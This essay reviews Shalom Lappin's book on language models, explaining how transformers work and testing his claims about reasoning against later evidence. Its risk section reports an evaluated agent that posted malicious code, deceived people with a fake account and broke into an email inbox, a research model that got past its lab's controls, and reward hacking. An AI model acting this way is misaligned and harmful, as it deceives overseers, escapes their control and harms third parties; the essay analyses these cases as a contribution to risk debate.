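# Shalom Lappin's "Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Revolution" on the abilities, limits and dangers of language models

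## The book, its reception and how a language model works

*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Revolution: Between Catastrophe and Utopia* (2025) is a short book for general readers by Shalom Lappin, a computational linguist at Queen Mary University of London. It is about large language models (LLMs), the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Lappin explains how these systems came about and what they can do. He also argues that people worry too much about machines that might wipe out humanity and too little about harms already under way, such as disinformation and the power of a few technology companies.

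Lappin came to computing from philosophy. According to King's College London's *Shalom Lappin*, he took his doctorate at Brandeis University in 1976, taught philosophy and then linguistics in Israel and Canada, and spent four years in IBM's natural language group before moving to London in 1993. From 2015 to January 2023 he directed a centre for the study of language and probability at the University of Gothenburg. On his website, *Shalom Lappin*, he writes that he uses AI models to study how humans acquire, process and represent linguistic knowledge.

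### From lectures to book

Lappin distinguished false alarms about AI from real dangers before ChatGPT was released. In *AI Dangers: Imagined and Real*, a three-page magazine article, Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) argued against the singularity, the idea that computers will improve themselves ever faster until they far surpass people. They saw the real danger as automation and the loss of jobs. By 2025, Lappin's list of real dangers was much longer.

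Lappin presented the core ideas of the book in three public lectures at Queen Mary in autumn 2024. On 15 October he traced the history of AI from the postwar years to the present, on 29 October he discussed "Dangers Imagined and Real", and on 12 November he covered regulation. The web page for the series, Queen Mary University of London's *Understanding the AI Revolution* (2024), lists the book under an earlier title, *Understanding Artificial Intelligence: Neither Catastrophe nor Redemption*, and as forthcoming from a different publisher, Polity Books. The book had its present title by late March 2025, when the university posted Queen Mary University of London's *New Book* (2025).

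CRC Press, part of the Taylor & Francis group, published the book on 15 June 2025, though the university had given the date as 16 June, the day of the launch party. The book has 124 pages and 19 line drawings, and HighBridge's audiobook edition of December 2025 lasts about five and a half hours. Lappin also gave a talk on some of the same material at a conference in Wrocław in November 2024. Cambridge University Press published the talk the following September as *The Deep Learning Revolution in AI* (2025), which includes a short account of the engineering.

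The book has seven chapters, averaging fewer than 18 pages each. "The Early Years" and "The Deep Learning Revolution" cover the history and the main technical innovations. "What Can Deep Neural Networks Do for Us?" is about applications. A deep neural network is a many-layered system of weighted units that learns patterns from data, and Lappin uses the term for current AI in general. The next two chapters, "Risks Imagined" and "Risks Actual", contain the main argument. "Towards a Rational Public Policy on AI", which shares its title with the third lecture, deals with technology monopolies, disinformation, bias, hate speech, intellectual property and inequality. The last chapter is titled "Conclusion".

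Lappin stated both parts of his thesis in the abstract of his second lecture. He argued that apocalyptic scenarios generally lack factual grounding in the abilities of existing systems or of those "likely to emerge in the foreseeable future". He also argued that AI is creating acute problems that people underrate because the dramatic scenarios hold their attention. A reader could accept either the engineering claim or the claim about public debate without the other. For example, someone might agree that disinformation gets too little attention and still think that a future system could escape human control. The engineering claim also depends on what was foreseeable in October 2024, which may have changed since.

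Lappin takes a position between two opposing views of AI. In his 2025 Quillette essay *Terminators and Parrots*, written four months after the book came out, he objected to Google DeepMind's view that artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive by 2030. He also objected to critics who call LLMs "stochastic parrots", meaning machines that merely recombine their training text.

### Reception

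Taylor & Francis opened its announcement of the book, *Urgent policy actions needed to address real AI threats, scientist reveals*, by calling on policymakers to regulate technology giants internationally, reform intellectual property and prepare for disruption to jobs. Most of the press coverage consists of that announcement. SciTechDaily's *AI Without Rules Is a Global Risk, Warns Leading Expert* (2025) is a lightly edited copy with a more dramatic headline and Taylor & Francis as the byline. It changes "speculative fears" about superintelligent machines to "far-off sci-fi fears", which sharpens the tone a little. TechXplore, another science news site, also carried the text, and Queen Mary University of London's *EECS professor reveals urgent policy actions needed to address real AI threats* is a reprint that credits TechXplore.

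In all of these versions, chip factories consume "up to 100 megawatts per hour". A megawatt is already a rate of energy use, so the "per hour" makes no sense. The repeated error shows how little the publicity was checked along the way, but it may not be in the book.

Web searches turned up no independent review of the book, even when aimed at *Times Higher Education*, the *Jewish Chronicle*, the library magazine *Choice*, the LINGUIST List and the New Books Network. This doesn't show whether the book is good or bad, but it leaves readers without a critic's chapter-by-chapter assessment of the argument.

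Lappin has kept publishing on the subject. Queen Mary University of London's page *Prof Shalom Lappin* lists a June 2026 paper, "LLM and Human Modes of Representation", which came out in a logic journal that November. In the same month, the interview site Faculti published a conversation with him about whether AI models that do what people do also do it the same way. The interview concerns his research on cognition rather than the book.

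### How a language model produces text

Lappin's case against the extinction scenarios depends on what language models are, so it helps to know how they answer a question. Suppose a model has to continue a sentence in Lappin's article that says candidates for a university position "give a talk on their research". The subject of the sentence is "candidates". Eleven words separate it from the verb "give", including three singular nouns, "position", "university" and "friend". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly write "gives".

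First, a program cuts the text into tokens. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces, so a model with a fixed vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand tokens can handle any text. Each token has a number that identifies a row in a large table. The row is a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and is called the token's embedding.

The model learns the embeddings, and tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Lappin describes the result as a conceptual map of which words occur together in the training data. He attributes much of the power of deep neural networks to this map, because the patterns carry information about both grammar and meaning. But the embedding table gives "position" the same vector whether the sentence is about a job or a chess game. It also contains no information about word order, which the model has to add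 separately.

The attention step brings in information from the rest of the sentence. Lappin presents its history as a series of attempts to deal with distant words. Early feedforward networks had no memory of earlier words. Recurrent networks, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, pass a memory from each word to the next, but simple versions have no control over what goes into it, and the fact that "candidates" was plural has to be preserved through eleven updates. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber added gates that filter the memory. The transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, dates from 2017. Instead of passing a memory from word to word, it compares tokens with each other directly, however far apart they are.

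To compare tokens, the model computes three further vectors, called a query, a key and a value, from each token's vector. When it has read as far as "teaches", the last word before the verb, it multiplies the query for "teaches" by the key of an earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products. A large total means that the earlier token matters here. The model does this for every token so far, scales the totals down, and converts them into positive weights that add up to one. It then multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results, and uses the sum to update the vector for "teaches". If "candidates" has a weight of 0.6 and "friend" a weight of 0.05, the updated vector contains much more information from "candidates" than from "friend", including the fact that "candidates" is plural.

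A transformer runs many such calculations side by side, and as Lappin explains, each can specialise in a different kind of information. One might track agreement between subject and verb while another links pronouns to names. The results then pass through further layers that repeat the procedure, dozens of times in large models. Because a transformer doesn't have to work through its training text one word at a time, much of the training can run in parallel, which made it practical to train on so much text.

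Finally, the model turns the last vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A score can be any number, positive or negative. To get probabilities, the model applies a function called softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all tokens

For a vocabulary of three tokens with made-up scores of 2, 1 and 0, the sum is 7.39 + 2.72 + 1 = 11.11, which gives the following probabilities.

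| Next token | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| give | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| are | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| gives | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Only the gaps between scores matter. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would produce the same probabilities, and each extra point of lead makes a token about 2.7 times as likely relative to its rival. No token ever reaches exactly zero, so the ungrammatical "gives" keeps a 9% chance in this toy case. (The attention weights come from the same formula, with the scaled totals in place of the token scores.)

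The system then picks a token. It can always take the most likely one, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities, which is why the same question can get different answers. Many systems also have a setting called temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores above become 4, 2 and 0, and the chance of "give" rises to about 0.87. The system adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. A full page of prose takes many hundreds of these rounds.

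No step in this loop checks whether the text is true. The 0.67 is only an estimate of how the text will continue. Lappin emphasizes this, saying that transformers do not attend to the factual content of their input and have no way of doing so. It is fair to say that the design does not attend to facts, but the claim that transformers have no way of doing so is stronger than the design alone can support. Facts about the world shape what people write, so a model that predicts their writing well has to pick up many of those facts.

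Pre-training sets the numbers, or weights, in the embedding table and all the layers above it. The model predicts the next token over and over across a huge body of text, and a training program adjusts the weights after each batch of errors. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In the example, the error is about 0.4 if the original sentence had "give" and about 2.4 if it had "gives". Lappin describes the adjustment as a walk downhill. The weights start at random values, and the program moves them step by step in the direction that reduces the error.

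Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model writes whole answers, people or automatic tests score them, and the training program changes the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Lappin's article covers pre-training and fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular field or task, but omits reinforcement learning. This omission matters for any argument about what a model can do that is based on how it works. Pre-training alone gives a model probabilities that follow what people tend to write. With reinforcement learning, the probabilities also follow what earned a reward, which for a computer program or a mathematical proof can depend on the answer being right. A model produces one token at a time with or without reinforcement learning, so very little about its abilities follows from the statement that "it only predicts the next token".

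## What language models can and cannot do, according to Lappin

In *Assessing the Strengths and Weaknesses of Large Language Models*, published online in November 2023 and in print in 2024, Lappin separated the arguments against language models that he considers weak from the limits he accepts. He returned to the question in June 2026 with experimental results on six tasks. His conclusion, which has held up less well than the rest of his view, was that the models mostly recognise patterns rather than reason.

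### Four arguments he rejects

The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues made famous the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper, and Noam Chomsky and colleagues say much the same. Lappin calls the charge false. He points to transformers that analyse medical scans and predict the properties of proteins, and to an experiment in which LLM-guided agents in a simulated world carried out commands that were not in their training data. The experiment is better evidence, because the work on scans and proteins often involves specialised systems rather than chatbots.

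Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text cannot connect words to things in the world or recognise what a speaker intends. Lappin answers that embeddings learned from text already capture much of a word's meaning. He adds that engineers can train models on images as well as text, and cites GPT-4 explaining what is funny about a photograph. This second answer works even if Bender and Koller are right that meaning needs a link to the world, because images can give a model that link.

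Chomsky and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also object that LLMs contain no grammar, in the sense of explicit rules for combining symbols. Lappin replies that they are assuming the answer to an open question. Nobody has established that people store their language as rules, and human grammar might also be spread across many weighted connections. Engineering results also support his position. Several groups, including one of his own, built networks that incorporate the tree structure of sentences, but these generally did not do significantly better than plain networks, and one did worse.

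The remaining objection is that people don't learn the way LLMs do. Lappin thinks it is too early to tell, and that the difference doesn't matter for engineering, just as it doesn't matter that planes don't flap their wings. Even if LLMs learn quite differently from children, they show that a system can learn a great deal of language without an inborn grammar.

In *Language Models Model Language* (2025), Borchmann, a researcher at the data company Snowflake, goes further than Lappin. Borchmann follows the linguist Witold Mańczak in defining language as everything that people say and write, and treats frequency of use as its main organising principle. On this view, asking for grounded meaning is like refusing to use a calculator until it understands what "1+2" means. Borchmann considers it irrelevant whether the model understands as a person does, but the question is central for Lappin, who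 wants to know how models and people each arrive at their answers. Borchmann's definition also does little to settle whether a model that writes fluently will draw the right conclusion from what it reads.

### The limits he accepts

The first serious weakness Lappin sees in language models is in drawing conclusions. In natural language inference tests, a system must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. BERT, a Google model from 2018, scored well on these tests. But substituting a few words could lower transformers' scores almost to chance, and BERT still scored well after Aarne Talman, Stergios Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues turned the sentences into nonsense. Lappin took this to mean that BERT was matching surface patterns.

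Two of those researchers, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), have now repeated the experiment with eight LLMs in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleting all the nouns from two inference tests. On MNLI, an older test, the systems that answer directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance. The same systems kept only 14–29% on ANLI, for which people deliberately wrote items to fool strong models. MNLI contains giveaways that remain when the nouns are gone, such as the negative words, like "not", that people often use when they have to write a contradiction. The same pattern appeared on 368 new items that none of the models could have seen, so memory of the test can't explain it.

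This supports Lappin's suspicion that models use surface cues, but it weakens the inference he drew from BERT, because a high score on nonsense may only show that models could pass the test using such cues. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, broke the pattern by keeping 38% on ANLI and 43% on MNLI, though Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran it on only 400 items per test and advise caution.

The second limit is that LLMs invent facts. Lappin describes a lawyer who sued the airline Avianca and cited six precedents, none of which the judge could verify. The lawyer had got them from ChatGPT, which told him they were real when he asked. Training on images doesn't solve this, because a model can accurately describe a picture of something that doesn't exist, such as a unicorn.

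LLMs also need orders of magnitude more text than a child hears, which leaves their development to a few large companies. Lappin agrees with Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman that a fair comparison would require training models on the amount and kind of language children get.

Finally, the models are opaque, partly because they pass their sums through functions that lose information. One common function turns every negative number into zero, so −3 and −5 both become 0 and the original number can't be recovered. Across many layers, this leaves no uniform way to work back from an output to its inputs. Researchers can probe a model or switch off parts of it, but Lappin considers these methods indirect. As an alternative, he and Jean-Philippe Bernardy built a fully transparent network. It was good at matching nested brackets but poor at subject–verb agreement in real languages.

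### How natural a sentence sounds

In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) compares models with people on language and reasoning. He starts with acceptability, which is how natural a sentence sounds to a native speaker. A model that has learned what English is like should give natural sentences higher probabilities. But a sentence's probability is the product of one probability per word, so every extra word lowers it, and a rare word lowers it a lot, however natural the sentence sounds.

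A score called SLOR (syntactic log-odds ratio) corrects for both effects:

SLOR = (log P_m − log P_u) ÷ number of words

P_m is the probability the model assigns to the sentence. P_u is the product of the frequencies of the sentence's individual words, regardless of their order. In this made-up example, logarithms are to base 10, so a logarithm of −7 means one in 10 million. "The" makes up one word in 10, "dog" and "near" one in 10,000 each, "slept" one in 100,000 and "aardvark" one in 10 million.

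| Sentence | Words | log P_m | log P_u | log P_m per word | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog slept | 3 | −7 | −10 | −2.3 | 1 |
| The aardvark slept | 3 | −10 | −13 | −3.3 | 1 |
| The dog slept near the aardvark | 6 | −16 | −22 | −2.7 | 1 |
| Dog the slept | 3 | −10 | −10 | −3.3 | 0 |

"The aardvark slept" has the same raw probability as the scrambled "Dog the slept", and the six-word sentence is a million times less probable. Dividing the log probability by the number of words removes the penalty for length, but "The aardvark slept" still scores the same as the scrambled sentence. Subtracting log P_u also removes the penalty for rare words. The resulting score measures how much more probable the model makes these words in this order than their frequencies alone would suggest.

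Lappin worked on three studies that compared language models' scores for sentences with human ratings. In 2017, a recurrent network reached a correlation of 0.53 using SLOR. In *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (Lau, Armendariz and colleagues, 2020), the best of the early transformers tested reached 0.70–0.74 with a correction for length alone. For *Predicting Sentence Acceptability Judgments in Multimodal Contexts* (2026), Jang, Ilinykh and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate sentences and got 0.89. The averaged log probabilities of smaller open models reached 0.79, and the researchers found further corrections unnecessary. The figures are only roughly comparable because the studies used different sentences and types of correlation, but the improvement is large.

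Models can closely match people's ratings of sentences but arrive at them differently. When Lau and colleagues had people read a short passage before each sentence, they rated bad sentences higher and good ones slightly lower. Lau and colleagues attribute this narrower range mainly to the mental effort of reading the passage. When Jang and colleagues used pictures instead, people's ratings hardly changed, but two of the four models that best predicted human ratings showed the narrower range. Lappin suggests that people can disregard a picture, while a model carries everything in its context forward, but two models out of four are weak evidence for a general rule about LLMs.

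In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues tested older transformers on sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". On the inner verb, "holds", the models did worse than chance. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that people get instructions before such a test, while the models had been given none. He put two example sentences in the prompt of a newer model, Chinchilla. The small version did at least as well as people, and the large one beat them on almost every structure. Lappin reports this fairly and accepts that models now often surpass people at grammar. But an apparent limit of transformers disappeared with a newer model and a better test, which should make readers wary of his evidence on reasoning.

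### Stories about film images

Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs Vision-Language Models*, a team that again includes Lappin, compared stories by people and by five models about the same sequences of film images. They scored each story on five measures:

- how far it keeps returning to a few people and things
- how varied the links between its parts are
- how often the topic changes
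- how steadily the characters stay in the story
- how closely it follows the characters in the pictures

Lappin reports a combined score of 0.50 for people and 0.45 for the best models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL. With longer and more explicit instructions, people scored 0.48 and GPT-4o scored 0.46. Lappin concludes that the models' stories lack the underlying coherence and creativity of human ones.

A gap of 0.05 or less is weak evidence for that claim, especially as some of the gap may come from story length. With the short instructions, people wrote about 76 words per story and the models about 177. Longer stories tend to mention more people and things, which lowers the first measure. When a new group of people wrote about 165 words under the longer instructions, the human score on that measure fell from 0.79 to 0.69, close to GPT-4o's 0.66. The topic measure has a problem too, since a story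 that jumped around at random would score very well on it.

Ilinykh and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. For Qwen3-VL, it was 13.6 on the human stories and between 3.1 and 4.3 on the models' stories. Perplexity was also higher on the human stories for two other models. The difference is clearer than the one in coherence, but it doesn't establish that people are more original, because typing errors also raise perplexity.

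### Inference and planning

Lappin's argument about reasoning depends on out-of-domain tests, which use cases that differ in kind from a model's training examples. He writes that performance "declines significantly" on these tests.

Lappin's main recent evidence on inference comes from Sadat and Caragea's *MSciNLI* (2024). They collected pairs of neighbouring sentences from computer science papers in which the second began with a phrase such as "therefore" or "in contrast", and deleted the phrase. Models and people then had to say how the two sentences were related. On a scale of 0 to 100, experts scored 89.3, non-experts 79.8, the best fine-tuned model (RoBERTa) 77.2 and Llama-2 51.8.

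Llama-2's low score is weak evidence about LLMs in general. RoBERTa had been trained on about 127,000 examples, while Llama-2 was given four in its prompt (Lappin says three). The wording of the prompt also greatly affected the score. The same Llama-2 scored 26.2 with a different four-example prompt.

A significant decline is also hard to find in these results. When Sadat and Caragea trained RoBERTa on computational linguistics papers instead, its score on their test fell by about two points, a drop that Lappin himself calls slight. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (Shaik, Sadat and colleagues, 2025) covers the more distant fields of psychology, engineering and public health. After training on the two earlier collections, RoBERTa scored 78.1 on this benchmark, against 78.8 on the earlier collections' own test items. The new items may be easier, but a model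 that had only learned how computer scientists write should have lost more than a point. Models that rely on prompts still did badly, with Phi-3, the best of four open LLMs, scoring 57.2.

The evidence on planning is stronger. In *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025) used three classic puzzles for which nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best answer. In one, graph colouring, the solver must use as few colours as possible to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. A second version presented this puzzle as an everyday problem, such as dividing friends among as few parties as possible while keeping former couples apart. A third inverted the rule, so that unlinked points had to differ, and adjusted the network to keep the right answer the same.

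Accuracy on the textbook versions fell as the problems grew. Changing the presentation also lowered accuracy, often by more than 20 points. With a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4o solved 60% of the textbook colouring problems, 55% of the disguised ones and less than 1% of the inverted ones. The result on the inverted problems is the best evidence for Lappin's view in any of these studies, because those problems were no harder. The effect of size is weaker evidence, because the number of possible answers grows very rapidly with the size of the problem. People would surely get worse too, and the study didn't test them for comparison.

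Lappin's summary leaves out the reasoning models in the same study. DeepSeek-R1 solved all of the textbook colouring problems, 97% of the disguised ones and 38% of the inverted ones. Duchnowski and colleagues still see such differences as evidence against a robust reasoning mechanism. But of the 100 failed attempts they read in which R1 worked without outside software, 93 hit the length limit before R1 reached an answer. That looks more like running out of space than reciting the answer to a familiar problem.

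### Proofs, diagnoses and open-ended work

BERT dates from 2018, Llama-2 from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024. Results from the autumn of 2026, after Lappin finished his paper, are a much harder test of his conclusion.

Lappin cites a study of neurology quizzes in which Claude 3.5 scored 76.8% whether or not it could see the scans, and another in which an OpenAI model scored over 90% but may have seen some of the quizzes in training. He concludes that LLMs are powerful at recognising patterns in medical images but not skilled at deep diagnostic reasoning without special training. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a test closer to what doctors do, in which Microsoft's system and generalist physicians had to ask questions and order tests in simulated cases. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were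 right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

An open problem in mathematics has no known answer to copy. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to the Live Science article *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If he is right, some of the key ideas came from people.

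The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a clearer case. The hypothesis was that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, and many results in computer science assumed it. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) described OpenAI's machine-checked proof that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of another refutation with no human input. A system that only repeated the assumptions in its training text would have treated the hypothesis as true.

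The best reply on Lappin's behalf is that these conditions are unusually favourable. A proof checker automatically accepts or rejects an argument, so a system can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works, and developers can reward it for correct proofs in training. The diagnostic cases also had known answers. Most work, such as drafting a business plan or a foreign policy, can't be checked so easily. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

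The reply is right about where models are most reliable, but it isn't enough to defend the claim about pattern recognition. A checker can only approve a good idea after something has produced it. An AI model helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) notes that the counterexample was very quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force. Lappin's test for reasoning is whether performance holds up on unfamiliar problems, and in mathematics it now does. He could still call the process pattern recognition, but we could no longer use that label to predict what models will fail at, so it could not support his case against extinction scenarios.

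Lappin's rejection of the stochastic parrot view has only become more convincing. His claim that models and people process language differently still holds, as does his point about how much data the models need. The proofs don't make the models less opaque, since checking a proof establishes that the answer is right but doesn't reveal how the model found it. Models also still make mistakes. Retraction Watch (October 2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, reported that a sign error caused the withdrawal. Lappin may still be right that LLMs are not general intelligences, but the evidence for that now has to come from open-ended work, which his six tasks, apart from the stories, barely test.

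## The dangers Lappin calls imagined

Lappin's chapter "Risks Imagined" deals with the fear that AI will become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people in nearly every field, and then wipe out humanity or take control away from it. His argument seems to have four steps:

1. We should take a danger from AI seriously only if it follows from what systems can do now or will probably be able to do in the foreseeable future.
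2. Scenarios about superintelligence don't meet this standard.
3. The attention they get leads people to underrate harms that AI is already causing.
4. Public policy should therefore set them aside.

This is a reconstruction in words other than Lappin's. The first step is an assumption that the argument needs. The second and third closely follow the abstract of his 29 October 2024 lecture, in Queen Mary University of London's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Lecture 2* (2024). The fourth is the least certain, because Lappin might still support some research on these fears even though, according to *Urgent policy actions needed to address real AI threats, scientist reveals*, he sets them aside and concentrates on immediate problems.

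Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues defended a similar view in more detail in a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*. They expect a superintelligent system to have good reason to keep us alive, because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres. That would change only if machines ran the whole economy, from mining to chip-making. Richards and colleagues think that this is a long way off and that each major step towards it would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

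### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano made the opposing case in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. As Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026), Christiano began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would run the world as people do now, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the chance of a takeover in that period at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

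A week later, Christiano said that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. A steady 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years, so his figures imply that the danger will grow. The comparison is rough, because the coin flip assumes development at full speed. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he had recently joined. His numbers are personal judgements, so his reasons matter more than the numbers.

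In reinforcement learning, the best way to score well is often to do the task properly, but graders make mistakes that a capable system can exploit. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary that mostly agrees with Lappin, gives the example of a program that developers trained to collect points in a racing game. They wanted it to win, but it learned to go round in circles collecting points.

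Christiano used a more worrying example, which Field describes in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). To complete a challenge during a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When people got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, created a fake user to argue for the code, and broke into the software maintainer's email.

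The problem gets harder if a system's work is too advanced for people to check. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosted the lectures, compares this to a five-year-old supervising an adult. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks better graders will help with the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

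Lappin warned in June 2026 that fluent text leads people to attribute agency to LLMs. He is right that fluency doesn't prove agency, but Christiano's argument doesn't assume that machines have humanlike desires. The racing program had none, and it still did something its developers didn't want. The GitHub case is evidence that current agents sometimes deceive people to complete a task. Whether more capable agents would do so on a scale that threatens human control depends partly on how quickly training methods improve.

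### How far ahead to look

Lappin's abstract doesn't say how many years "the foreseeable future" covers. The length matters because safeguards take time to build. If we could foresee a danger only three years ahead but needed five years to develop a reliable defence, waiting until we foresaw the danger would leave us unprotected for two years.

Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can secure those algorithms against theft. He thinks this would take at least a few months, possibly six to twelve. Otherwise, if the companies later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their work and race ahead. He admits that few people share this view.

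Richards and colleagues answer that the unknowns multiply as we look further ahead, so planning around distant forecasts is impractical. That is a good reason not to write detailed rules for the machines of 2060, but a weaker reason to delay defences that would be useful under many forecasts, such as better security or ways to detect deception.

Present limits are also poor evidence about later systems. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 have already made many of Lappin's doubts about reasoning out of date. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because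 of safeguards or alignment training. This supports Lappin's view of the systems that existed that summer, but it gives little reassurance about their successors, because AI companies are working to remove those limits.

Lappin calls the scenarios unlikely, but an unlikely disaster can still deserve attention. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI could lead to outcomes such as extinction. That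 is 500,000 times Price's limit, although the 5% is a guess rather than a rate based on counted accidents.

Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction is infinitely bad, even a minuscule chance of it outweighs every other problem. The comparison is a good objection to treating extinction as infinitely bad, but not to worrying about a 5% chance of a very large, finite harm. Price also replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The researchers could be badly wrong, but to set the danger aside, we would need good grounds for thinking that the true probability is tiny. A list of things current models do badly doesn't provide them.

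### AI that does AI research

The fastest routes to superintelligence involve runaway self-improvement, which Lappin was already arguing against in 2017. The mathematician I. J. Good called it an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. It could begin once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers.

Some researchers doubt that LLMs could start such a process. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) compare LLMs with an ideal predictor that considers every program that might have produced its data. They gave 26 versions of open models streams of digits to continue, and compared them with a simple method that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A predictor that gives this method a tenth of its weight can never assign the data a probability more than ten times lower than the method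 does. After 24 digits, the best model assigned a probability about 23 times lower than the simple method did, and the median model assigned one about 100 billion times lower.

Zenil and colleagues conclude that LLMs cannot improve themselves into a singularity unless developers combine them with symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and programs. But their largest model had 35 billion parameters, and predicting digits is very different from running experiments with code and other tools. Developers can also combine LLMs with symbolic tools, such as the proof checkers used in mathematics.

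More direct evidence comes from the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. So by October 2026 there was quite a lot of evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. In July 2025, Brookings had seen "not a shred of evidence" of this, and concluded that there was plenty of time to solve the alignment problem.

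People presumably choose tasks that they think suit an agent, so the 46% is not the share of OpenAI's research that AI can do. A few hours' work is also much easier than deciding what a laboratory should study for the next year. But the success rate doubled in seven months, so it is hard to treat automated research as a distant prospect.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

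The two reports are compatible. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half spent writing code and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 55 days, which is less than twice as fast. An intelligence explosion would require AI to speed up nearly all of the work, including the slowest parts.

DeepMind's position has also become less clear. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI helping to build its successors, known as recursive self-improvement, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

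OpenAI's autumn pause is evidence about control rather than speed. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reports that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Richards and colleagues could reasonably call this a checkpoint that worked, since people noticed the problem and intervened. But the model still got past the company's controls, and a more capable one might be harder to catch.

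AI is now doing part of the work of AI research, and a leading company has had trouble containing a model. These developments don't amount to an intelligence explosion, but they give the scenarios some of the factual grounding that Lappin found lacking in 2024.

### Whether extinction warnings distract people

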